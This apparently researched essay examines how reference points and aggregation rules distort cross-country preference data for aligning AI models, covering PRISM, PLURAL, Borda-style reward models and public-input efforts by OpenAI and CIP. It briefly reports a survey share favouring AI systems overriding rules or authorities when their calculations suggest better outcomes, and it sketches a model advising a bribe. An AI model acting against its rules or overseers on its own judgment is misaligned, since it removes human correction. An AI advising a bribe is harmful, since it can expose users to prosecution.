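PRISM's 21 language models date from 2023, so its ratings are now better evidence about people than about AI. Its 75 countries are those where participants were born. Participants lived in only 38 countries, and none reported living in Nigeria or India, although 19 were born in Nigeria and nine in India. A developer who used these 28 people to represent Nigerians and Indians would be relying on emigrants, whose reference points may have changed.

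Wu and Bodhwani's inventory, which runs to October 2026, includes several newer resources that could help with reference points. PACT, a study of 200 people in five countries, separates what people would choose from what they believe the norm is. Rushes contains 44,226 choices that 8,167 users made one after another, so researchers can check whether a person's preferences change over time. WorldValuesBench keeps 42 background variables for World Values Survey respondents, which allows comparisons within countries.

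### Why a shift cancels in a choice

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, is the usual way to turn choices into scores. It gives each answer a utility *u*, which measures how good a person finds it. The chance that the person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ))

With equal utilities the chance is 50%. A lead of one unit raises it to 73%, and a lead of three units to 95%.

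If utility is the judgement from the earlier model, *x* − *w* · *r*, and the person holds both answers to the same standard, the difference is:

(*x*ₐ − *w* · *r*) − (*x*ᵦ − *w* · *r*) = *x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ

The reference level no longer appears. Suppose everyone perceives answer *a* at quality 7 and answer *b* at quality 6, *w* is 0.5, and people are used to help of quality 3 in country A and quality 8 in country B.

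| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement of answer *a* | 5.5 | 3 |
| Judgement of answer *b* | 4.5 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing *a* | 73% | 73% |

Ratings would show the 2.5-point difference between the countries' judgements, but the choices are identical. Reporting shifts don't affect the choices either, as in any forced choice. The same holds for a choice among four answers, as in Community Alignment. The chance of choosing *a* is then e^*u*ₐ divided by the sum of the same term for all four answers. A shift common to all four answers multiplies every term by the same number, which cancels.

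Kirk and colleagues had participants rate answers on a 100-point slider, partly because ratings show how strongly people prefer an answer, and because analysts can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. They later wrote that it might have been smarter to ask participants to rank the answers, or to both rate and rank them, since ratings are harder to compare between people. To rank the 21 models, they converted the ratings into wins and losses, counting differences of up to about five points as ties. This corrects for people who rate every answer higher or lower than others do, but not for every response style, because someone who uses only a narrow part of the slider produces more ties.

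People's choices between answers have not so far revealed larger differences between countries than ordinary value surveys do, although this might be expected if people's own norms shrink the differences in those surveys. Before building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers expressed opposite ends of one of the two main dimensions of cultural difference in the World Values Survey. The first dimension contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change, and the second contrasts economic and physical security ("survival" values) with individual autonomy. People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the dimensions explained little of the variation between countries.

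This is evidence against large hidden differences in what people want from a chatbot in everyday use, but not against hidden differences in values generally. A request for productivity tips may not make anyone think about religion, and each set included a balanced answer that people with quite different values could accept.

### What does not cancel

As with the AI tutor and the AI doctor, a shift doesn't cancel when people hold the two options to different standards. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cope with a death in the family. Answer *a* gives advice as a doctor would, and answer *b* offers comfort as a friend would. People may judge the first by the doctors they know and the second by their friends. The difference between the utilities is then:

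(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) − *w* · (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

Suppose everyone perceives the medical answer at 7 and the sympathetic one at 6, as before, with *w* at 0.5 and friends at quality 5 everywhere. In a culture where doctors have quality 3, people judge the answers at 5.5 and 3.5, and 88% choose the medical one. In a culture where doctors have quality 8, the judgements are 3 and 3.5, and only 38% choose it. A developer might conclude that the first culture values expertise and the second values sympathy, although people in both perceive the answers identically. The numbers are invented, and whether people use separate standards like this for AI answers is an open question.

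Countries can also seem to differ because their people ask about different things. Suppose that in each of two countries, 80% of people prefer cautious answers to health questions and 30% prefer cautious answers to cooking questions. If health questions make up three quarters of the prompts in the first country and one quarter in the second, and the rest are about cooking, people choose the cautious answer 67.5% of the time in the first country and 42.5% in the second.

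PRISM has this problem because participants chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. They also found that the ranking of models depended on the topic. For example, zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything. So when mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, the cause could have been their values, their prompts or chance. Chance is possible because random groups of 100 participants produced very noisy rankings, and PRISM has only 118 people born in Africa and 60 born in Asia.

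The answers on offer matter just as much, because people can only choose from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found little variety in the answers they produce by default. Only 15% of sets of four answers to everyday prompts included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When the researchers told a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

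How much the answers shown to raters differ affects what a model can learn from their choices. Zhang and colleagues simulated raters with known values by having GPT-4o always pick the answer closer to a given value, and then trained models on those choices. Models trained with ordinary sets of answers expressed the value better than the original models only about as often as chance would predict, while those trained with deliberately varied answers did so roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The raters' preferences were equally clear in both cases, but the ordinary answers differed little in how well they matched those preferences.

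The language of the answers can make countries with the same preferences look different. Models that answered in English mostly expressed secular values and autonomy, while some models that answered in Hindi moved towards tradition and security. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries prefer a religious answer and half a secular one. If people in one country choose among three similar secular answers and one religious answer, the secular vote is split three ways. The religious answer gets 50% and each secular one about 17%, so a Bradley-Terry analysis gives the religious answer the highest utility. If people in the other country choose among three religious answers and one secular answer, the secular answer gets the highest utility, and the two countries appear to have opposite preferences.

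Differences in how consistently people choose don't cancel out either. If a poor translation leads people to pick at random half the time, a true 73% preference shrinks to about 62%. The estimated difference in utility then falls by half, and people in that country seem to care less about the distinction than they do.

### Training a model to match a country

PLURAL builds its comparisons from replies to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. For each respondent, a language model uses the person's background and replies to invent a situation in which they might ask an AI for advice, then writes one answer that fits the replies and one that contradicts them. No respondent compared the two answers, so the comparisons lack the advantage of real choices, even though they look like them.

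A reporting shift can therefore end up in the training data as a difference in values. Two people may care equally about work, but one calls it "rather important" and the other, who has a stricter idea of "important", calls it "not very important". The language model could then write opposite preferred answers for them. Agarwal and colleagues instruct the model to take sides and not to sound neutral, which makes this more likely. However, the model is given replies to related questions together. If someone rates family, work and leisure all one step too low, it can still infer which matters most to them.

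Agarwal and colleagues also removed 18 of the survey's 59 groups of questions because they concern perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, or personal beliefs and habits, such as attending religious services. They reasoned that such answers don't show what an AI should recommend. The filter also helps with reference points because it removes ratings of institutions, for which the evidence from immigrants is strongest. But it keeps questions about what people consider important, which the reference-group effect and the deprivation effect can distort.

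To test whether a model can learn from the data, the researchers trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. An AI judge scored each model's answers to 900 dilemmas, and the researchers compared these scores with the country's scores in GLOBE, an older study based on the answers of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). However, if the managers judged their society by local standards, a model could reduce its error by copying the resulting shift in their answers.

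People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged whether a trained model's answer or the original model's was more typical of values commonly held in their country, and they chose the trained model's 66% of the time. Hanel found that people often misjudge their compatriots' values, so a model can do well on this question by matching what people think their compatriots value, even if they are wrong.

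The following example of how such a model might treat an emigrant is inferred from the way it learns. Suppose that in a country where clerks ignore anyone who doesn't pay them, many survey respondents say bribes are sometimes justifiable. They may mean when there is no other way to get a permit. PLURAL is designed to preserve such views, so if a respondent calls bribery justifiable, the dataset contains arguments for it. A woman from this country moves to Denmark, mentions where she is from, and asks the model what to do about a delayed permit. If the model has learned that bribes are justifiable but not under what condition, it might suggest a payment that could get her prosecuted. It might also give this advice to people in her home country years after the government had ended corruption in its offices.

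The model equation shows why country averages alone can't prevent this. In the benefits chatbot example, the data contain the judgements, 4.5 for country A and 2 for country B, but not the reference levels behind them. Someone who moves from A to B and adopts B's office as their standard would rate the chatbot 2, but a model given only their country of origin would predict 4.5.

The studies of immigrants suggest that this kind of error would be common for opinions about institutions. In Röder and Mühlau's data, immigrants' trust depended much more on how well their new country was governed than on how well their old one was. Core values may change less after a move, so the country of origin may be a better guide to them.

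Matching the new country's average does not solve the problem either. Suppose that 10% of a country's residents are immigrants, and that 80% of them would accept an AI decision on a benefit claim, compared with 40% of natives. The national figure is then 44%. A model that gives everyone a 44% chance of accepting matches that figure but is 36 points too low for immigrants. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that a perfect match for a population can hide large errors for the groups within it.

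However, current methods only weakly reproduce differences between countries. Agarwal and colleagues found that their five trained models preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. A simpler training method, which imitates the preferred answers without using the rejected ones, preserved 30%. If training weakens differences due to reference points as much as it weakens other differences between countries, the resulting error may be small for now, but it would grow as the methods improve.

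Researchers could test models against existing surveys. The European Values Study, whose data Voicu and Tufiş used, includes thousands of people born abroad. Researchers could ask a model to answer as someone born in Romania who has lived in Germany for 20 years, and compare its answers with what such people told the survey. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring whether a label moves a model's answers towards the real answers of the group it names, and not just away from the model's usual answers. Adding "born in Romania" could change the model's answers but move them further from those of Romanians in Germany.

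### Steps for a new dataset

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to give good advice about public services in Brazil, Nigeria and Spain. Asking people to choose between answers is the best way to collect data for teaching the model which answers to give, because a shift that affects all the options equally cancels out. But the developer also needs to know whether the preferred answer is any good, and choices alone don't measure that. After each choice, the developer could ask whether the person would act on the answer they picked. Both kinds of shift can affect responses to this question, so they need the same caution as ratings, and a few anchoring vignettes might help. Participants should also be able to reject all the answers and write a better one, as Zhang and colleagues allowed in a pilot study with about 200 people per country.

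Everyone should also see a shared set of prompts and answers, translated by people who know both languages. Translating only the prompts and letting a model write new answers in each language would again give people in each country different options. The answers should come from a model told to vary them and from people in all three countries, since even Zhang and colleagues' varied sets often lacked a traditional answer. Some prompts have no equivalent elsewhere. For instance, the researchers did not translate a question about the SAT, an American university entrance test, for every country.

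The number of people needed per shared prompt depends on how the data will be used. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people, each prompt received about 1,000 choices per country, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Ten people per prompt is enough to study disagreement across many prompts, but the margin of about 31 points is too wide to compare two countries on a single prompt.

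People's own prompts are still worth collecting because they show what people in each country ask. If each person completes 30 tasks, 20 could use prompts shared across countries and 10 could use the person's own. The developer would then compare countries only on the shared prompts.

A few shared items should have an obvious best answer. Zhang and colleagues included tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt, and removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks. Comparing pass rates between countries would also show whether annotators in one country choose less consistently, perhaps because of a bad translation.

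The developer also has to decide what to record about each person.

| Fact | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Country of birth and other countries lived in | Separates people who stayed from people who moved |
| Age on arrival and years in the country | Indicates which institutions the person remembers, and whether the effect fades |
| Recent use of the service, and how well it worked | Estimates the reference level directly |
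| Whom the person would ask if there were no AI | Shows which service might be the standard |
| Experience with AI | Affects the quality people perceive |

Questions about the service could prompt people to use it as a standard when they choose. The developer could ask a random half of the participants these questions before they choose and the other half afterwards. If the two halves chose differently, that would show that thinking about the service changes the choice.

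Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment provides enough of this information. In PRISM, 88% of participants lived in the country where they were born, which leaves only about 180 who had moved, spread across many pairs of countries. Community Alignment has about 104 immigrants in France and 64 foreign nationals in Italy, but it uses these categories as substitutes for ethnicity, and the published breakdown gives neither their countries of origin nor their years of arrival. The Italian category can also include people born in Italy and exclude immigrants who have become citizens. With one measurement per person, the smallest difference between immigrants and others that the French sample could reliably detect is about 0.3 standard deviations, seven times the effect that Aksoy and colleagues found on trust. A new dataset would need a much higher share of immigrants than the general population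 has.

Recruitment can also change the reference points in the data. Zhang and colleagues required all annotators to know some English, because the instructions were in English, and about 82% of those in India had at least a post-secondary degree. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. Young, educated English speakers may compare a chatbot with foreign services that most people in their country have never used. Instructions in local languages and in-person interviews would reduce this bias but cost more.

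### The privacy cost

Facts about migration make people easier to identify. In PRISM, more than 20 countries of birth are listed by only one participant each. Someone who knows that a colleague from one of these countries took part could find the colleague's record and read their conversations. Kirk and colleagues note that the conversations include views on abortion, religion and immigration, as well as disputes at work. They replaced names with codes, checked the texts for personal details, let people withdraw their data within 14 days and prohibited users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that a risk remains.

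Adding dates of migration would increase that risk. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 immigrants and publishes 20 countries of origin, three bands for age on arrival, three for length of stay, four age groups and two sexes. That makes 1,440 combinations, with an average of 1.4 people in each. If the developer replaces the country of origin with three levels of institutional quality, there are 216 combinations with about nine people each. Some combinations would still contain only one person, so the developer would have to merge the smallest groups. Researchers could study whether worse institutions in the country of origin lead to different choices, but not whether Venezuelans differ from Hondurans.

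For refugees and people without legal status, exposure could lead to deportation or endanger relatives in their home country, and no improvement in a chatbot would justify that risk. The developer should not ask about legal status, and should keep what people write in their own words out of any public file that includes their migration history.

Most of the dataset doesn't need to include migration history. To train the assistant, the developer mainly needs people's choices and their experience of the service. That experience is less identifying than migration history and measures the reference point more directly. Migration history matters for finding out whether the reference point is the cause. A separate group of immigrants could provide it after giving specific consent, and approved researchers could analyse the records on a secure server without downloading them.

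## Combining values across countries

A developer who has collected good preference data in Brazil, Nigeria and Spain still has to decide what the assistant should do when people in these countries disagree. This requires an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's ratings or rankings into one collective ranking. Every rule depends on an assumption about which comparisons between people are meaningful, and reference points can make those comparisons misleading.

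### What each rule assumes

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule for producing a collective ranking from people's rankings alone can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work whatever people's rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always decide the result.

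Ratings contain more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for ratings if one person's can't be compared with another's. Researchers can avoid the result by assuming that some comparisons between people are meaningful.

One option is to assume that differences are comparable, so that the step from 4 to 5 means as much in one country as in another. This is enough for summing, because A has a higher sum than B whenever the total gains from choosing A over B exceed the total losses. John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for summing in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society all choose consistently between gambles, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Society's preferences must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and equal weights make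 sense only if a unit of utility means the same for each person.

The other approach is to assume that we can compare only levels, so we can tell who is worse off but not by how much. This is enough for the worst-off rule, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that, under this assumption, a rule that meets Arrow's conditions must follow one fixed position in society, such as the worst-off or the best-off. Anyone who cares about equality will choose the worst-off.

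| Assumption | Changes to the ratings that must not affect the result | Typical rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rankings only | Any change that keeps each country's order of the options | Voting |
| Comparable differences | Adding a different number to each country's ratings | Summing |
| Comparable levels | Converting all ratings with the same formula, if higher ratings stay higher | Helping the worst-off |

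*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) rejects a more basic assumption, that people's values take the form of a utility to be maximised, and argues that it limits how well AI systems can align with diverse cultures. For example, someone may believe that a human must answer for any decision about a person's livelihood, and refuse to give this up for any gain in accuracy. Summing utilities would turn that conviction into a large number, which a big enough gain for other people could outweigh.

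### Two countries and two policies

Suppose two countries of equal size have to share one policy for an AI system, either A or B. People in country 1 rate A at 8 and B at 6. People in country 2 rate A at 4 and B at 5. The table shows what happens when only country 2's ratings change.

| Country 2's ratings of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Lowest rating of A | Lowest rating of B | Sum favours | Worst-off rule favours |
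| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 5 (original) | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | A | B |
| 7 and 8 (3 added to both) | 15 | 14 | 7 | 6 | A | A |
| 4 and 7 (gap stretched from 1 to 3) | 12 | 13 | 4 | 6 | B | B |

A different reference point could produce either change. In the model (judgement = *x* − *w* · *r*) with *w* = 0.5, both of country 2's ratings rise by 3 if its reference level for both policies is 6 points lower. If the reference level is 4 points lower for B only, B's rating rises from 5 to 7 and A's stays at 4.

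A reference point that shifts all of a country's ratings by the same amount can make the worst-off rule pick the wrong option, but it doesn't change which option has the higher sum. The sum can favor the wrong option when the gap between a country's ratings of the two options changes, either because people hold the options to different standards or because they tend to choose extreme answers. Such changes can also make the worst-off rule pick the wrong option, although they don't in the table. For example, the rule would switch to A if country 2's ratings doubled to 8 and 10.

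A vote between the two countries is tied in all three rows. If country 1 had more people, a vote by population would favour A in every row. So neither change alters the result of a vote, but some other reference-point effects can. If country 2 held B to a standard 4 points stricter than in the original case, its rating of B would fall to 3, below its rating of A. Both countries would then rank A first, and the result would look unanimous.

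The worst-off rule has a further problem when people's standards reflect the services they have. In the benefits chatbot example, everyone perceives the same quality, but people with a good benefit office rate the chatbot 2 and people with a bad one rate it 4.5. The rule would give priority to the better-served country, so adaptive preferences would distort the choice of whom to help. A developer who wants to help those with the worst service should apply the rule to a measure of the service, such as its error rate, rather than to satisfaction.

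Multiplying the ratings is a compromise between summing and the worst-off rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the first answer has the higher product (known as *Nash welfare*), because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Multiplying all of one country's ratings by the same positive number doesn't affect which option has the higher product, but adding or subtracting a number can. With the original ratings, the product is higher for A, by 32 to 30. If a stricter standard lowers both of country 2's ratings by 2 points, the product is higher for B, by 18 to 16.

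### The voting rule inside model training

Developers who train a model on people's choices are using an aggregation rule, even if they don't intend to. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard reward models, which use the Bradley-Terry model, rank answers in the same order as the *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real training only approximates the rule.

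The rule is attractive for data from many countries because it uses only choices, and a shift common to all the answers does not affect which one a rater chooses. It also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Suppose that 60% of raters live in country 1 and 40% in country 2, and that they rank three answers to a sensitive question as follows.

| Answer | Rank in country 1 | Rank in country 2 | Average share preferring it to another answer | Majority contests won |
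| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 1 | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| Evasive | 3 | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The balanced answer has the highest Borda score, although 60% of people prefer the frank one to both alternatives. But many developers first reduce the choices between each pair of answers to whichever answer the majority prefers. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, which counts how many majority contests each answer wins. The frank answer comes first under that rule, so a step that looks like removing noise from the data changes which country's preference prevails.

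The Borda result also depends on the evasive answer, which everyone considers worse than the balanced one. Without the evasive answer, the frank answer wins by 60% to 40%. This dependence violates Arrow's third condition and lets a developer change the winner by adding an answer that nobody would choose.

People can exploit the same weakness. If everyone in country 1 pretends to like the balanced answer least, its score falls from 70% to 40%, and the frank answer wins with 60%. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if any of three or more options can win, every rule that picks a single winner from rankings either rewards dishonest answers in some situations or lets one person decide. Paid raters who see a few random prompts have little reason to lie, but an organised group might if it knew its answers would shape a model used by millions.

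Training can then magnify a small majority. In the standard method, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

P_original(answer) · e^(β · score)

P_original is the answer's probability before this training, and β determines how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the model originally gives two answers with equal probability, and 60% of people prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ by about 0.41. The trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time if β = 1 and 98% of the time if β = 10, which leaves only 2% for the answer that 40% of people prefer.

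The biggest drawback of using only choices is that they don't show how much people care. If 60% of people prefer the first answer by 1 point and 40% prefer the second by 3 points, the second has the higher total utility. If everyone prefers their answer by 1 point, the first has the higher total, even though the choices are the same. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem remains when people choose with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. That model can turn a 60–40 split into a difference in utility, but only by treating people as if they all had the same utilities and their choices differed by chance.

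One way to limit the damage is the *maximal lottery*, which chooses answers at random, with probabilities such that no other way of choosing would beat it in a majority vote on average. If three countries of equal size rank three answers in a circle, so that each answer loses to one of the others by two countries to one, the lottery gives each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues compare rules by their *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable welfare to the welfare the rule delivers. Distortion grows with η, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. For large η, distortion is at least about η for standard training and at most about η/2 for the maximal lottery. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee lower distortion than the maximal lottery.

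These are worst cases, and the typical loss may be much smaller. They also assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. The lottery does little for a permanent minority, because if one answer beats each of the others by a majority, even one of 51%, the lottery always chooses it.

Data with several comparisons per person would help more. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that identifying the answer a more egalitarian rule would favour takes at least two comparisons per person, and that two are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Community Alignment has about 65 choices per person, so it might support such an analysis, though most of the choices concern different prompts. Even with more comparisons, nobody can verify that a unit of estimated utility means the same in Brazil as in Italy.

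### Scaling everyone to the same range

Another approach keeps the ratings but rescales them so that each country's lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This removes any effect that shifts or stretches all of a country's ratings together, and it prevents a country from gaining influence just because its people tend to choose extreme ratings. Analysts can also rescale each person's ratings this way.

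With only two policies, scaling reduces the ratings to a vote, because each country gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other. Suppose there is also a policy C, which country 1 rates 0 and country 2 rates 3.

| Policy | Country 1, original and scaled | Country 2, original and scaled | Sum of scaled ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 → 1 | 4 → 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 6 → 0.75 | 5 → 1 | 1.75 |
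| C | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 |

B wins. But if country 2 rated C at 0 instead of 3, its scaled rating of A would be 0.8, and A would win with 1.8. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how much country 2 dislikes C, a policy that neither country wants.

Country 2 could also exploit the method. If it honestly rates C at 0, A wins, but it can make B win by claiming to dislike A as much as C. Scaling therefore gives countries a reason to exaggerate, so extreme answers may be strategic.

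The deeper problem is that scaling treats the distance between the best and the worst option as equally important to everyone. A country whose people would barely notice the difference between the policies gets as much influence as one where a bad policy would cost people their income. Scaling also can't correct errors that arise when a country judges policies by different standards, for example if country 2 judges only B by a lower standard.

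### Agreement across groups and limits on harm

Some organisers of public consultations look for proposals that people in otherwise opposed groups support, an approach they call *bridging*. Suppose support for one proposal is 90%, 85% and 35% in three countries, while support for another is 66%, 63% and 60%. The first has the higher average, 70% to 63%, but a rule that requires a majority in every country would accept only the second.

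This gives each country some protection from the others, which makes it attractive for rules that apply to everyone. It can also reveal common ground that polls miss. In the United States, the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives what political bias in an AI system would look like. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that more than 70% agreed across political groups, and that the process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for testing models.

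But a majority requirement makes the result depend on levels, as the worst-off rule does. If people in the third country have a stricter idea of what counts as "agree", measured support for the second proposal might be 45% instead of 60%, and the proposal would fail. The country with the strictest standard effectively gets a veto, and people who understand this can use that veto deliberately. When no proposal passes, the current rule stays, which suits whoever benefits from it.

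The result also depends on how people are grouped. A religious minority that makes up a tenth of every country could oppose the second proposal unanimously without affecting the majority in any of them. Organisers could count that minority as a separate group, but every additional group makes agreement harder, and they have to decide which groups deserve a veto.

A less demanding approach is to maximise the sum but limit how much any group can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops training methods that do this and applies them to preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The methods assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome.

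In the two-country example, suppose that neither country may end up with a policy it rates more than 2 points below its favourite. With the original ratings, country 2 rates A one point below its favourite, and country 1 rates B two points below its favourite. Both policies are allowed, so A wins because its ratings have the higher sum. Adding 3 to all of country 2's ratings doesn't change these differences, so A still wins. But if country 2 rates A 3 points below B, the limit rules out A. Uniform shifts therefore don't affect this version of the limit, but it still assumes that 2 points mean the same in both countries. A limit based on a minimum rating, such as 5 out of 10, would bring back the problem with levels.

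### Separate models and settings

The countries could avoid most of these comparisons by choosing separate policies. Country 1 would get its favourite, A, which it rates at 8, and country 2 would get its favourite, B, which it rates at 5. Nobody would have to compare an 8 in one country with a 5 in the other.

Local adaptation can also fix outright failures. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and local organisations tested AI systems on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included the local context. A model that gives correct answers about registering to vote in Colombo is better for Sri Lankans under any aggregation rule.

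For values, the gain from using a separate model in each country is smaller than it seems, because most disagreement is within countries. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer frank answers, and the rest prefer cautious ones. If the countries are equally large, a single frank model suits 60% of people, while using a frank model in the first country and a cautious one in the second suits 70%. In this example, a sixth of the variation in preferences lies between the countries, much more than the 5 to 7% that Bautista and colleagues found for attitudes to AI.

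National settings can also make minorities worse off. A single global model might include a view that is common worldwide but unpopular in one country, while that country's own model might leave it out. A government might demand control of the setting and use it to suppress criticism. The developer still has to decide how to treat emigrants, who may fit neither their old country's setting nor their new one's.

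Developers can group people by preference instead of nationality. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each cluster of people with similar preferences, then show users several answers or choose the model closest to a user's stated preference. Personalised methods estimate a reward for each user. Since one person supplies little data, these methods usually assume that everyone's preferences are combinations of a few shared components.

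Letting users choose a setting requires no comparison between people, which is a strong argument for it in matters of tone or advice about daily life. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. And it doesn't work for decisions that affect others. If a model helps one user write political propaganda, the people who receive it also have an interest in the rule the model follows. For such cases, countries still need a common rule or a way of resolving conflicts between their rules.

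### What OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project did

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public input to revise the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjective topics. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

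OpenAI then looked for changes to the text in two ways. A reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the AI ranking closer to the participants' rankings. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd. Its internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt, considering safety policy and risks that the rankings could not show, such as mass manipulation.

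The automated method comes closest to an aggregation rule. It relies on rankings, so it wouldn't be affected by how harshly or generously people use a rating scale. But it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and OpenAI doesn't describe any weighting by country. About a third of participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If everyone's rankings counted equally, American views had roughly eight times the weight they would have in a representative sample of the world. All participants had to be able to read English.

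Agreement with the AI ranking averaged 80%, but it may have differed between countries. If Americans agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the average could still be 80%. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements can reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and left them for future research. It also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. So the exercise tested whether a company can turn shared preferences into rules, but largely didn't address the harder problem of deciding between countries that disagree.

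There seems to have been no second round. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms like this one. In October, it reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). People in every country could accept all five values and still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

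The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) repeatedly collects opinions from more countries through its Global Dialogues. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes in an online discussion, according to CIP's *Global Dialogues*. CIP gives two different counts for 2025, seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries in one report and six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants in another. Prolific, which recruits the participants, says it balances each sample of 1,000 by region, population size and demographics.

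Sampling in proportion to population gives equal weight to each person rather than each country. India would supply about 175 of 1,000 participants and Portugal about one. This choice is defensible, but it can decide the result. If country 2 in the earlier example had three times as many people as country 1, the sum of the original ratings would favour B by 21 to 20. Proportional sampling also leaves too few participants in most countries to estimate their views precisely from a single round. With 1,000 people from around 70 countries, the average country has about 14 participants and a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points.

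CIP describes its method as "bridging-based and structured aggregation", meant to capture both majority views and minority concerns. *Democracy and AI* gives no formula, so it isn't clear how much support a proposal needs in each group, or which groups count. The headline results are simple percentages of all participants. For example, 28% wanted an AI system to go against existing rules or the authorities when its calculations point to a better result. Such a percentage counts everyone equally and, like OpenAI's rankings, doesn't show how strongly people feel. Unlike a ranking, it depends on how readily people say they agree.

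Reference points can also affect a global figure, such as the 58% of participants who rated AI above their elected representatives. Two people with the same opinion of AI can answer differently if one has corrupt representatives and the other has competent ones, so the figure combines opinions of AI with opinions of politicians in some 70 countries. It would be a poor basis for a rule about how much authority AI should have everywhere, since the answer could change in any country that elected better politicians.

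According to CIP, Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. This use is more modest than writing a model's rules, and it depends less on the aggregation rule, because an evaluator who learns that many people worry about fairness can test for fairness without deciding whose worry counts most.

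CIP also runs evaluations for individual countries, which avoid comparisons between countries. Its Samiksha project in India, with the data company Karya and Microsoft Research, has collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations of AI answers. These can show which model serves Indian users best in health care or farming. But combining judgments across India's languages and regions is also a problem, because a farmer in Bihar and a farmer in Kerala may not judge the same advice by the same standard.
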